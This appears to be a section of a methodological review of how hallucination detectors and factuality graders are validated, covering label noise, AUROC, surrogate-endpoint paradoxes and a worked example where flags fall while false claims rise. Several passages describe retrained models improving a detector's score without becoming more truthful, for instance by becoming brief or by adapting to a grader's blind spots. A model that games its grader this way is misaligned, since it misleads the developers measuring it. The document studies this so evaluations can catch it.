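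Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, build relevance into the basic unit of scoring. They start from a list of points that a good answer should cover. A sentence earns credit only if it is factually correct and contributes enough to those points. Precision P is the share of sentences that earn credit, and recall R is the weighted share of points covered. The combined score is

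(1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

where a β above 1 gives more weight to recall and a β below 1 gives more weight to precision. Suppose a concise answer has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4, and a thorough answer has the reverse. With β at 2, the thorough answer wins by 0.67 to 0.44. With β at 0.5, the concise answer wins by the same margin. A developer who chooses β after seeing the results can choose the winner, so the weights should be public before the comparison.

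Scoring conventions can matter as much as explicit weights. VeriScore gives a precision of zero to any answer with no claims. The model that Amatya and colleagues trained with FAITH often gave one-word answers, and its precision on general fact-seeking prompts was 10.1%, or 78.1% when answers without claims were excluded. The combined VeriScore result also depends on K, the number of claims needed for full recall. When K rose from 5 to 29, the result for the same set of biographies fell from 0.44 to 0.33.

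The developer in the example could sensibly name one main outcome, such as the share of relevant claims that are false, and set limits on the others. They could count the retraining as an improvement only if the share of questions answered and the number of relevant true claims fell by no more than a stated amount.

### How reliable verified labels are

Every outcome measure requires labeling answers or claims as true or false, which is difficult even for short answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an answer can fail an exact-match test because the reference list omits a valid alternative. When Amatya and colleagues replaced one language-model judge with another, up to a third of the labels changed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

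Factuality is harder to measure in long answers. Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore on 300 claims, 50 from each of six models. Two of the researchers independently judged whether web search results supported each claim, without using their own knowledge or seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Both thought that 24 of the 300 were not really claims.

The two annotators agreed on 78% of the claims they could compare, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.50. That implies chance agreement of about 56%, so the observed agreement was only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

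VeriScore matched the annotators' consensus on 84% of claims. This figure excludes the claims on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably harder. VeriScore agreed with the individual annotators on 80% and 75% of claims, about as often as they agreed with each other.

In an audit, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It is therefore too strict, which can lower a score substantially. VeriScore gave the biographies from the original, untrained model a precision of about 35%. If the audit's rates applied to them, the share of supported claims would be about 57% (0.97 × 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.65). This estimate is rough because the audit sample deliberately included equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and of relevant and irrelevant ones.

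Since the annotators relied on search results, the audit tested how well VeriScore checks claims against those results, not whether the results were adequate evidence. To test the effect of the evidence, Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Precision fell by about twenty points for the models that wrote long answers. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported. The models trained with FactGRPO and FLAME also moved from below the original model to above it in the ranking.

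Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general fact-seeking prompts. These drops are upper limits, because only 55% of the claims the language model filtered out were actually irrelevant, while 99% of those it kept were relevant. Ryu and colleagues found a similar weakness in the graders they considered for training, which agreed fairly well with stronger models about whether a sentence was correct but less well about whether it was necessary.

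Expert labels can also be unreliable. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers hid some claims with known labels among the rest, and the specialists labelled only 60.8% of these correctly. Four out of five hidden claims contained a planted error, so a specialist who rejected everything would have scored about 80%. Many of the mistakes must therefore have been plausible false claims that the specialists accepted.

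The specialists did much better as auditors, reviewing cases where an AI agent disagreed with the existing label and gave its evidence. After four rounds, their accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9%. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) also used a model to find missed errors. A language model suggested possible errors in summaries and people decided which were real, raising the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131. Under the earlier labels, a detector that correctly found one of the missing errors would have been marked wrong.

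High agreement between annotators is possible, but it depends on the task. Niwa and colleagues had two people relabel 50 claims, and all the labels agreed on 94% of them. But the relabellers saw the passage that the original annotators had used, so they did not have to find the evidence themselves. The original labelling cost about $7.50 per claim, and the annotators still could not settle 29% of the claims from the pages they had.

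### How label errors distort a detector's apparent accuracy

Errors in the labels can make a detector look worse or better than it is. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) works out when each happens. The paper uses AUROC, a common measure of accuracy, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ones give 1.

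Random label errors put some correct answers in the "wrong" group and some wrong answers in the "correct" group. The groups become more alike, so the detector appears to separate them less well. Let a be the share of "correct" labels that are right and b the share of "wrong" labels that are right. If the label errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, the result that Santilli and colleagues derive simplifies to

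measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

Suppose a detector has a true AUROC of 0.85. If 90% of the labels in each group are right, its measured AUROC will be 0.78. With the rates from the VeriScore audit, 97% and 65%, it will be 0.72. The same shrinkage applies to every detector tested on these labels, so with enough data their ranking should still be right.

This protection disappears when the detector and the labels tend to make the same mistakes. If a wrong answer is labeled correct and the detector gives it a low uncertainty score, the detector's mistake counts as a success, and in the extreme case, a detector tested against its own verdicts would get a perfect score.

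A hallucination detector and the method used to label answers as correct or incorrect can share errors even if they share no software. Santilli and colleagues found that several uncertainty methods assign higher uncertainty to longer answers. Some automatic labelling methods, which compare an answer's words with those of a reference answer, also tend to mark longer answers as wrong. With these labels, answer length alone looked competitive as a way to detect errors. When a language model labelled the answers instead, length ranked last. The model's labels also agreed better with those of human annotators on 450 answers.

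Using one grader for both training and evaluation is a more direct source of shared error. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to correct its own hallucinations, using activation probes to supply the reward. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the probes' training data. Gemini also graded the finished system, which produced 58% fewer hallucinations by that measure. If Gemini systematically accepts some kind of false claim, the probes can learn to accept it too, and the final grading will miss it.

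Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that most of their labels are "internally consistent by construction". They also checked labels by hand, which is better evidence against shared errors than Gemini's agreement with itself. Without its correction system, the trained model made about as many claims per answer as before training (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not simply learned to say less. But that count and the comparison of overall quality also came from Gemini.

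Santilli and colleagues warn against using one language model as both the judge and part of the detector, although they expect the effect to be limited when the judge makes few errors. Ryu and colleagues used one model as the grader in training and another, GPT-5.4, for the final evaluation. Using two graders helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Chen and colleagues trained with their own faster version of VeriScore and evaluated with the original, partly to show that the model had not just adapted to one judge. Both versions get their evidence from Google Search, so a false claim that is common on the web could pass both.

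## How accurate detectors are and what that accuracy shows

Most published accuracy figures measure how well a detector separates answers that researchers have labelled true from those they have labelled false, usually on one model's answers at a time. These figures mainly show whether a detector flags doubtful answers well, rather than whether it can fairly compare two versions of a model.

### AUROC and calibration

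The usual measure of accuracy is AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a false answer as more suspect than a true one. Suppose a detector scores seven answers from 0 (safe) to 1 (suspect). The three false answers get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the four true ones get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The false answer at 0.9 ranks above all four true ones, the one at 0.6 above three, and the one at 0.3 above two. The detector orders 9 of the 12 possible false-true pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75.

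AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it at 0.75, but the average score would fall from 0.46 to 0.23. A detector is calibrated if the size of its scores matches how often the answers are false, so that about 30% of the answers it scores at 0.3 are false, about 60% of those at 0.6, and so on. A calibrated detector can still rank answers poorly. If it gave all seven answers 0.43, it would match the true share of false answers (three in seven) but have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance.

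The developer is comparing average scores, so the comparison depends on the detector's calibration staying the same between the old and new versions. Suppose retraining changes only the style of the answers, and this lowers every score by 0.1. The AUROC stays at 0.75 and the same number of answers are false, but the average score falls from 0.46 to 0.36.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how common errors are, but the chance that a flagged answer is false does. *HalluScan* (2026) tested detectors on small models that got 93% of TruthfulQA's questions wrong but only 2.5% of those in ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. At those error rates, a detector that flagged 80% of false answers and accepted 80% of true ones would flag 758 of 1,000 TruthfulQA answers, and 98% of those would be false. It would flag 215 of 1,000 ARC-Challenge answers, and only 9% of those would be false. The share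 of ARC-Challenge answers flagged, 21.5%, would be almost nine times the real error rate.

Few detectors come with a guaranteed error rate. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2026) combines several uncertainty scores and sets the threshold using prompts that a model answers correctly. With enough of these prompts, the method keeps the rate of false alarms below a chosen limit, but it doesn't limit the number of missed hallucinations. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels on the calibration prompts, which come from word overlap with a reference answer.

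### Word overlap, answer length and human labels

Many detector studies have labeled answers using ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference. Answers scoring below 0.3 count as hallucinations. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested this practice on about 11,600 questions from three datasets, using answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. It measured the AUROC of six detectors with ROUGE-L labels and again with labels from a language-model judge, GPT-4o-mini.

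On Mistral's answers, all six detectors did worse on average with the judge's labels than with ROUGE-L labels, which are based on word overlap. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a model's words are under its own predictions, dropped the most. On one dataset its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower figure; relative to the starting value, the drop is 31%. On Llama's answers, three of the six did better with the judge's labels, including semantic entropy, which rose only slightly (0.751 to 0.760). So word-overlap labels don't always make detectors look better, but they can change which one ranks highest. On Llama's answers, the detector eRank came first with ROUGE-L labels and fourth with the judge's.

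The judge is also an imperfect standard. Three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers, a sample that deliberately included cases where the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed. The judge's agreement score with these labels was 0.72, and ROUGE-L's was 0.14. This is good evidence that the judge's labels are more accurate than ROUGE-L's, at least for short answers with a known reference.

Answer length explains part of the discrepancy. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the ROUGE-L cutoff, whether or not they were right. EigenScore, which compares a model's activations across several sampled answers, correlated with length at 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. The detector's scores and the ROUGE-L labels therefore shared an error, the problem Santilli and colleagues warned about.

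But length also predicted the judge's labels. When the prompt included example answers, the average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.71 on Mistral, higher than four of the five detectors in that comparison. On Llama its AUROC was 0.72, higher than only one of the five. Santilli and colleagues had found length to be the weakest signal when a language model supplied the labels, so how well length predicts them seems to vary with the questions and models. If a detector's score tracks length, training a model to be brief could lower the score without correcting any of the claims it still makes.

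Human labels give a more direct test. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used two existing collections of responses that people had checked for hallucinations, Begin and HaluEval. GPT-4 as a judge did best overall, with an average F1 score (which balances missed errors against false alarms) of 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for guessing. A classifier called Critic scored between 0.74 and 0.83 on the three parts of Begin but only 0.49 and 0.53 on the two parts of HaluEval, so validating it on Begin alone would not have revealed how poorly it did on HaluEval.

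Agreement between detectors was also weak evidence. Two detectors made the same correct predictions on more than 80% of the responses in parts of Begin, but only because both labelled every response a hallucination and most of them were.

Kulkarni and colleagues also ran the detectors on new answers from 37 models, ranging from 125 million to 70 billion parameters. The detectors mostly correlated weakly with one another and sometimes led to opposite conclusions about the same model. For example, Google's Gemma models often declined to answer. Critic and GPT-4 gave them good scores for this, while K-BertScore, which measures similarity to a source text, gave them poor ones. Only GPT-4's scores consistently showed an effect of model size. Nobody had checked the new answers by hand, so the experiment can't show which detector is right.

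### Scores that respond to other properties

Some detectors respond more strongly to other faults than to falsehood. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) studied three statistics that summarise the shape of a model's internal activity. They wrote template answers to questions about multiplication, the dates of historical events, and how many times a word appears in a list. They made some answers wrong, hesitant, irrelevant, incoherent or incomplete, and fed all the answers to Llama 3.1 8B.

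The hidden score measures how spread out the activations are. For the largest factual errors, its AUROC was 0.92 in multiplication, 0.69 in history and 0.53 in counting, but only 0.57 with the three subjects pooled. Typical scores differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, so a change in the mix of questions could move the average score more than a change in accuracy would.

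On the same pooled data, the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.94 for irrelevant answers and 0.83 for incomplete ones. A retrained model that kept to the question and finished its sentences would get a better score even if its facts were no more accurate. For incoherent answers, which repeated themselves with different numbers, the AUROC was 0.03, meaning the detector almost always rated them as safer than correct answers.

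Yeats and colleagues largely fixed the problem with pooled subjects by comparing each answer with copies of itself in which the number was changed by up to 5. This raised the pooled AUROC for small errors from 0.56 to 0.96. The method requires knowing which words contain the answer and how to alter them, which is easy for a product or a date but much harder for a paragraph of biography. All these figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported the result from the best of the model's 32 layers for each test.

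Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue more generally that an accuracy figure describes a detector and a benchmark together. The scoring rule alone can change the figure a great deal. Belikova and Rykov took answers in which several people had marked the hallucinated words, treated one person's marks as a detector's output, and compared them with the majority view of the others. The same marks received an average F1 score of 0.65 when the rule gave credit for each correct character and 0.29 when it required exactly the same boundaries.

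### The strongest results

The best recent evidence for detectors comes from *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026). It tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets and four models, with the same prompts, answers and labels for every detector. The table gives AUROC for four of the detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. SAPLMA is a probe trained on labelled examples, and this version of SelfCheckGPT looks for contradictions between sampled answers.

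| Task | SAPLMA | Perplexity | SelfCheckGPT | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Summaries | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Science | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Code | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Tool use | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
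| Multilingual questions | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

SAPLMA's 0.93 for tool use is the highest score in the main results. At that level, a company could catch many bad tool calls by reviewing a small share of all calls. For summaries, no detector scored above 0.70 on any of the four models. Semantic entropy did much worse at question answering here than in *The Illusion of Progress*, which reported 0.76 for the same model. That study used different questions and ten sampled answers instead of five, so the gap illustrates Belikova and Rykov's point.

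The probes also had favourable conditions. Li, Fang and colleagues split each dataset into training and test questions, so they always tested a probe on questions like the ones it was trained on. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers, and the researchers excluded refusals. A detector trained on one dataset and applied to a new product would probably do worse.

Detector accuracy also varied between models. SEP, a probe that estimates semantic entropy from a single answer, had an AUROC for question answering of 0.81 on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.66 on Llama 3.2 3B and 0.65 on Qwen3 8B. Someone using SEP scores to compare Llama 3.1 8B with either of the other two would be using a good detector for one model and a mediocre one for the other.

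Tuning a detector on a small sample can also make it look better than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a language-model judge that graded code quality from 1 to 5. On the 15 code directories used for tuning, the judge gave the same grade as senior engineers 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, the same prompt matched 51.9% of the reference grades. If the full set includes the original 15, the judge matched 12 of those and only 16 of the other 39 (41%).

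The labels may account for part of that fall. Engineers graded only the 15 directories, and a second model tuned to imitate the engineers graded the rest. The judge assessed code quality rather than facts, but a team that adjusts a fact-checking prompt until it agrees with a few dozen human labels runs the same risk. The team can address this by measuring agreement on labels it did not use for tuning.

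### Four levels of validity

Even with perfect labels, these experiments would not answer the developer's question, because they mostly test verdicts on individual answers. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) distinguishes four claims that people make when they call an automated evaluation valid. The paper is about companies that want to release a change to an AI product without first testing it on users. Its true outcome is user behaviour, such as whether a support agent's customers get their problem solved. The same four claims apply when the outcome is truth.

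At the lowest level, the detector's verdicts on individual answers agree with human verdicts. At the next level, its scores rank different models in the same order as careful verification would. The third level concerns individual claims within a trial. Among claims with the same score, the chance of being true doesn't depend on whether the old or the new version of the system wrote them. This is the core of Prentice's criterion, named after the statistician who proposed it. At the highest level, across many changes to AI systems, the effect on the score predicts the effect on truth. Medical statisticians call this trial-level surrogacy, and the meta-analyses of colon cancer trials provided evidence of this kind.

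Schultzberg thinks the third level is hard to assess for AI products, because the evaluation scores an output while the outcome is measured on users. Truthfulness is easier to assess at this level, because a person can check the same claim that the detector scored.

Schultzberg proves that the third and fourth levels can each hold without the other. Suppose that flagged claims are false more often than unflagged ones in one retraining, but less often in another retraining on different questions. Suppose also that in both cases, a claim's chance of being false depends only on whether it was flagged, not on which version wrote it. The third level then holds both times, but fewer flags mean fewer errors in the first retraining and more in the second.

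A high AUROC doesn't establish that a detector's score is a good surrogate, and a score can be a good surrogate even when the AUROC is low. Suppose a detector always flags the right number of claims but picks them at random. If retraining a model cuts its share of false claims from 20% to 10%, the flagged share also falls from 20% to 10%. The score measures the effect of retraining exactly, although the detector is useless for finding errors and its flags don't account for the difference between the two versions of the model. Real detectors are unlikely to behave like this.

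| Level | Evidence needed | Studies that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Single output | Detector verdicts and trusted labels for the same answers | *The Illusion of Progress*, Kulkarni and colleagues, Yeats and colleagues, Li, Fang and colleagues, *HalluScan*, and Wahi for code quality |
| Ranking of systems | Average scores and verified error rates for many models | None; Kulkarni and colleagues compared scores for 37 models, without verified error rates |
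| Unit within a trial | Scores and verified labels for claims from both versions | None |
| Intervention | Effects on the score and on verified truth for many changes | None |

Studies at the lowest level can still rule out a detector for flagging and reveal sensitivities, such as to length or relevance, that a developer should check for in a comparison. They don't give the probability that a fall in the score reflects a fall in errors. Estimating that requires a record of how past changes affected both the score and the errors.

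### A laboratory's reported hallucination rate

Laboratories often present factuality as a comparison between models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* listed factuality among the areas where the two cheaper models benefit from the advances behind GPT-6 Astra. The safety documentation for the October update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has separate headings for hallucinations and for performance in cases that users flagged. If the flagged cases come from an older model's conversations, that model failed in most of them, so a new model could do better on them just by making its mistakes in other conversations.

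OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart for GPT-5 from the year before, shows what can make up such a rate. It reports three measures for real ChatGPT use with web browsing switched on. The last column below is an estimate from the first and third, assuming that the error rate is calculated over all claims together.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Incorrect claims per response |
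|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

The models with lower error rates also made fewer correct claims. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main made about 0.4 fewer incorrect claims per response and 0.9 fewer correct ones. The trade-off was better for gpt-5-thinking, which made about 0.8 fewer incorrect claims than o3 and 0.5 fewer correct ones.

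Readers can't safely combine rates from different reports. In its 2026 documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI notes that figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from previously published ones. A model's name also may not be enough to identify the version tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex were running different versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026.

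The GPT-5 chart doesn't give the grader's error rates separately for the old and new models, which is the most important validation for this comparison. A single rate of agreement with human checkers, pooled over all the models, would reach only the lowest of Schultzberg's levels. If the grader wrongly rejected 4% of GPT-4o's true claims but only 1% of gpt-5-main's, that difference could produce most of the 3.3-percentage-point gap between the two models. The grader's error rates would have to differ much more to account for the 8.2-point gap between o3 and gpt-5-thinking.

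## How a score can improve while truthfulness falls

If a grader makes different mistakes on two models, it can exaggerate a real improvement, or even give the new model a better score when it is less truthful than the old one. Medical statisticians have studied this kind of reversal for about two decades, and much of their analysis applies to hallucination detectors.

### The surrogate paradox

In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) defined the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the true outcome, yet the treatment makes the true outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even with markers that meet several earlier formal definitions of a good surrogate.

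In *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (2013), Tyler VanderWeele described three ways the paradox can arise. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* presents them as questions to ask about a proposed marker:

- Might the treatment harm patients in a way that doesn't involve the marker?
- Might the marker go with better outcomes only because something else causes both?
- Might the treatment change the marker in different patients from those whose outcome depends on it?

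Answering "probably not" to all three is reassuring, but it relies on judgment. Statisticians have also derived formal conditions that exclude the paradox, and *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) includes some that researchers can test on observed data. Each of VanderWeele's three problems has a counterpart in hallucination detection.

### Falsehoods that the detector misses

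Torcetrapib improved patients' cholesterol but also had harmful effects that a cholesterol test doesn't measure. Similarly, retraining a model can add false claims of a kind that a detector doesn't catch. Detectors based on repeated sampling are especially likely to miss false claims, because a model may repeat the same mistake in every sample.

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) asked four language models each question three times and studied the cases where all three answers were wrong. For example, when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, one model answered "baseball" every time, but the correct answer is football. Disagreement between answers was a good sign of error when the wrong answers varied (AUROC 0.80 to 0.96), but no better than guessing when the model mostly repeated one wrong answer (0.34 to 0.55). Part of this gap is built in, because the researchers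 used agreement to sort the errors into the two groups. But a smaller gap (0.08 to 0.29) remained when they measured how much the full responses differed in wording or meaning.

The mix of errors also depended on the model. Repeated errors made up 16% to 30% of Dream's errors, depending on the dataset, and 59% to 77% of Qwen2.5 7B's. Dream and another model, LLaDA, both failed on 347 questions. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated an error while Dream's answers varied, and the reverse happened on only 17. Replacing one model with another can therefore change how many errors a detector catches, even on the same questions.

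Suppose a detector flags 80% of varying errors, 10% of repeated errors and no correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the old model makes 300 varying errors and 100 repeated ones, so the detector flags 250 answers. Retraining makes the model more consistent, with 100 varying errors and 350 repeated ones. The detector now flags only 115 answers, although errors have risen from 400 to 450.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) argues that when a model has settled on a wrong association, comparing its answer with outside evidence is the most direct way to detect the error. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes another kind of detector, an automated judge, that missed 49% of the hallucinations in one dataset and 81% in another. On a different type of hallucination, it mostly erred the other way, wrongly flagging 56% of the acceptable cases. A change in the kinds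 of mistakes a model makes could therefore move this judge's average score in either direction.

### Topics the model knows well

*Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions* (Ju and Geng, 2010) attributes the paradox to unobserved confounders, which are unmeasured factors that affect both the surrogate and the outcome. For a hallucination detector, one such factor is how familiar the model is with a topic. A model tends to write confidently and correctly about famous people, and to hedge and make more mistakes about obscure ones. A detector that responds to hedging will flag answers about obscure people more often, so its flags will correlate with errors even if it can't tell a true answer from a false one on the same topic.

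Suppose a model gives 100 answers on familiar topics, of which 90 are true, and 100 on obscure topics, of which 40 are true. A detector flags 10% of the answers on familiar topics and 60% of those on obscure topics. Within each group, it flags true and false answers at the same rate. Overall, 53% of flagged answers are false, compared with 25% of unflagged ones, so the detector appears to work.

Retraining then teaches the model to write about obscure topics with the same confidence as familiar ones. The detector flags 10% of answers in each group, so the overall flagged share drops from 35% to 10%. If the model also guesses a little more on obscure topics, so that only 35% of those answers are true, the overall share of true answers falls from 65% to 62.5%.

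A mixed test set can hide this weakness. *Grounding Probes* (2026) applied one activation probe to answers from six models, whose hallucination rates ranged from 9.3% to 55.8%. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.896 when calculated separately for each model, but was 0.924 for all the answers together. Pooling raised the AUROC because the probe also gave higher scores to the models that hallucinated more. The increase was small, and the probe clearly did detect errors within each model. With a weaker detector, much more of the apparent accuracy could come from differences between models or topics.

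### Better scores on answers that were already true

A drug may improve a marker mainly in patients who gain nothing from the change. Suppose a drug raises the marker by 2 units in 90 patients whose survival doesn't depend on the marker, and lowers it by 1 unit in 10 patients whose survival does. The average rises by 1.7 units, but the 10 patients for whom the marker matters are worse off. Similarly, a detector score can improve because the detector stops flagging claims that were already true.

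In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) trained a small Mistral model on about 1,000 examples of financial writing, then had the original and trained models write financial summaries of the same 240 texts. An automated check for unsupported statements about trends or conditions, such as "revenue increased", flagged 17.9% of the original model's summaries but only 3.8% of the trained model's. A developer who ran only this check would have reported a large improvement, but a second check, for invented sums of money, flagged 5.4% of the original model's summaries and 82.5% of the trained model's.

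That improvement came mostly from a drop in false alarms. On synthetic texts that contained no absolute amounts, the check for trends flagged 41.2% of the original model's summaries. In a sample of flagged cases, Li and Liu found that the model had usually just repeated phrases such as "remained stable" from the source. The check flagged none of the trained model's summaries of these texts, although they all contained invented sums of money. Across the whole test, 97% of the trained model's summaries included the words "operating cash flow of USD", which never appeared in the original model's summaries.

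The detector also misses some falsehoods in this case, because the check for trends was not designed to catch invented amounts. The check for amounts also raised false alarms, flagging some of the original model's summaries for figures they had correctly copied from company filings, so the true increase in invented amounts was probably slightly larger than the scores suggest.

### A second measurement of the same answer

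Unlike blood pressure, a detector score does not help cause the outcome it stands for. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) treats the score and a trusted label as parallel measurements of the same response. Retraining changes what the model writes, which affects both whether the answer is true and how the detector scores it. Raising the detector's threshold would make it flag fewer claims without changing which ones are true.

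The 2007 definition of the paradox therefore doesn't strictly apply, since it requires the surrogate to affect the outcome. Landesberg and Narayan use a looser version, in which a better score only has to correlate with better answers. They warn that the paradox can occur even when the correlation is high.

The problem is simpler than in medicine, where a drug can do harm through unknown biological paths. For a detector that either accepts or flags each claim, the flagged share depends on only three numbers: the share of claims that are true, the detector's sensitivity (the share of true claims it accepts) and its specificity (the share of false claims it flags). If the detector is better than chance and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a lower flagged share means a lower share of false claims. So the score can improve while truthfulness falls only if sensitivity or specificity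 changes.

All three of VanderWeele's problems appear as changes in these rates. When the model in the first example started repeating its errors, the detector's specificity fell from 63% to 26%. When the model became more confident about obscure topics, sensitivity rose from 75% to 90% and specificity fell from 53% to 10%. In the financial experiment, the check for trends stopped flagging accurate summaries, which raised its sensitivity.

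Crayton (2026) points out in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* that epidemiologists have long called this problem differential misclassification. A medical test that misses more cases in one group of patients than in another gives a biased estimate of the difference between the groups. A practical advantage with language models is that people can measure the detector's error rates directly by checking a sample of claims from both versions.

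### The arm-dependent error formula

Schultzberg gives a formula for how much a change in error rates distorts a comparison. Let p0 and p1 be the shares of true claims from the old and new versions. Se0 and Se1 are the detector's sensitivity on each version, and Sp0 and Sp1 are its specificity. The detector accepts some true claims and also some false ones, so the share it accepts from the old version is

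Se0 × p0 + (1 − Sp0) × (1 − p0)

Now suppose the detector had the same error rates on the new version. It would accept a share of

Se0 × p1 + (1 − Sp0) × (1 − p1)

Subtracting the old version's share from this gives (Se0 + Sp0 − 1) × (p1 − p0). The second factor is the true effect. The first, which Schultzberg calls λ0, is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags true and false claims at the same rate.

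If the error rates do change, the accepted share changes further. A higher sensitivity adds (Se1 − Se0) × p1, because the detector accepts more of the true claims. A higher specificity subtracts (Sp1 − Sp0) × (1 − p1), because it accepts fewer of the false ones. The full formula is therefore

measured effect = λ0 × true effect + b

where b = (Se1 − Se0)p1 − (Sp1 − Sp0)(1 − p1).

The measured effect is the change in the share of accepted claims, so a positive number means fewer flags. When the error rates are equal in both arms, b is zero and the detector only rescales the true effect. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, λ0 is 0.85, and a true gain of 2.0 percentage points is measured as 1.7. The developer would slightly underestimate the improvement but get its direction right.

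The term b doesn't depend on the size of the true effect, so it matters most when two versions are close in quality. In Schultzberg's example, the share of good outputs rises from 63% to 65%, a true gain of 2.0 points. The judge's specificity stays at 0.95, but its sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.87 because it is slightly less likely to accept good outputs in the new system's style. The rescaled gain is 1.7 points, and b is −0.03 × 0.65, or −1.95 points. Adding the two gives a measured loss of 0.25 points. One known cause of such differences in sensitivity is that language-model judges tend to rate their own outputs more highly.

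The distortion b can't be larger than the bigger of the two changes in error rates. The resulting limits on the true effect are often too wide to be useful. If a developer saw the loss of 0.25 points and knew only that neither error rate had changed by more than 3 points, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2.

Schultzberg's derivation assumes that error rates are constant across all tasks in a comparison. Crayton derives an equivalent formula using each arm's average error rates, so it also holds when a detector makes more errors on some claims than on others.

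### How flags fell from 24.0% to 14.8%

The formula can explain the developer's announcement. Suppose careful verification shows that 80% of the old version's claims are true but only 75% of the new version's. The detector accepts 90% of the old version's true claims and 97% of the new version's. It flags 80% of the old version's false claims but only 50% of the new version's. These rates give the following counts for 10,000 claims from each version.

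| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 8,000 | 7,500 |
| False claims | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| True claims flagged | 800 | 225 |
| False claims flagged | 1,600 | 1,250 |
| Total flagged | 2,400 (24.0%) | 1,475 (14.75%) |
| False claims accepted | 400 | 1,250 |

The announced 14.8% is 14.75% rounded. The detector flags far fewer claims from the new version, even though that version makes 500 more false claims. The number of false claims the detector misses more than triples.

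The formula divides this result into its parts:

- λ0 is 0.90 + 0.80 − 1, or 0.70.
- The true effect is −5 points, which the detector would measure as −3.5 points if its error rates stayed the same.
- Higher sensitivity adds 0.07 × 0.75, or 5.25 points.
- Lower specificity adds 0.30 × 0.25, or 7.5 points.
- The measured effect is −3.5 + 5.25 + 7.5, or 9.25 points.

The share of accepted claims therefore rises by 9.25 points, from 76.0% to 85.25%. If the error rates had stayed the same, the flagged share would have risen from 24.0% to 27.5%, and the developer would have seen that the new version was worse. Either change in the error rates would have hidden the decline, with an apparent gain of 1.75 points from the higher sensitivity alone or 4 points from the lower specificity alone.

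A retrained model might name people and sources more fully, which would make its true claims easier to confirm with a search. Its false claims might also be closer to the truth, such as the right award with the wrong year, so a detector would find pages that seem to support them.

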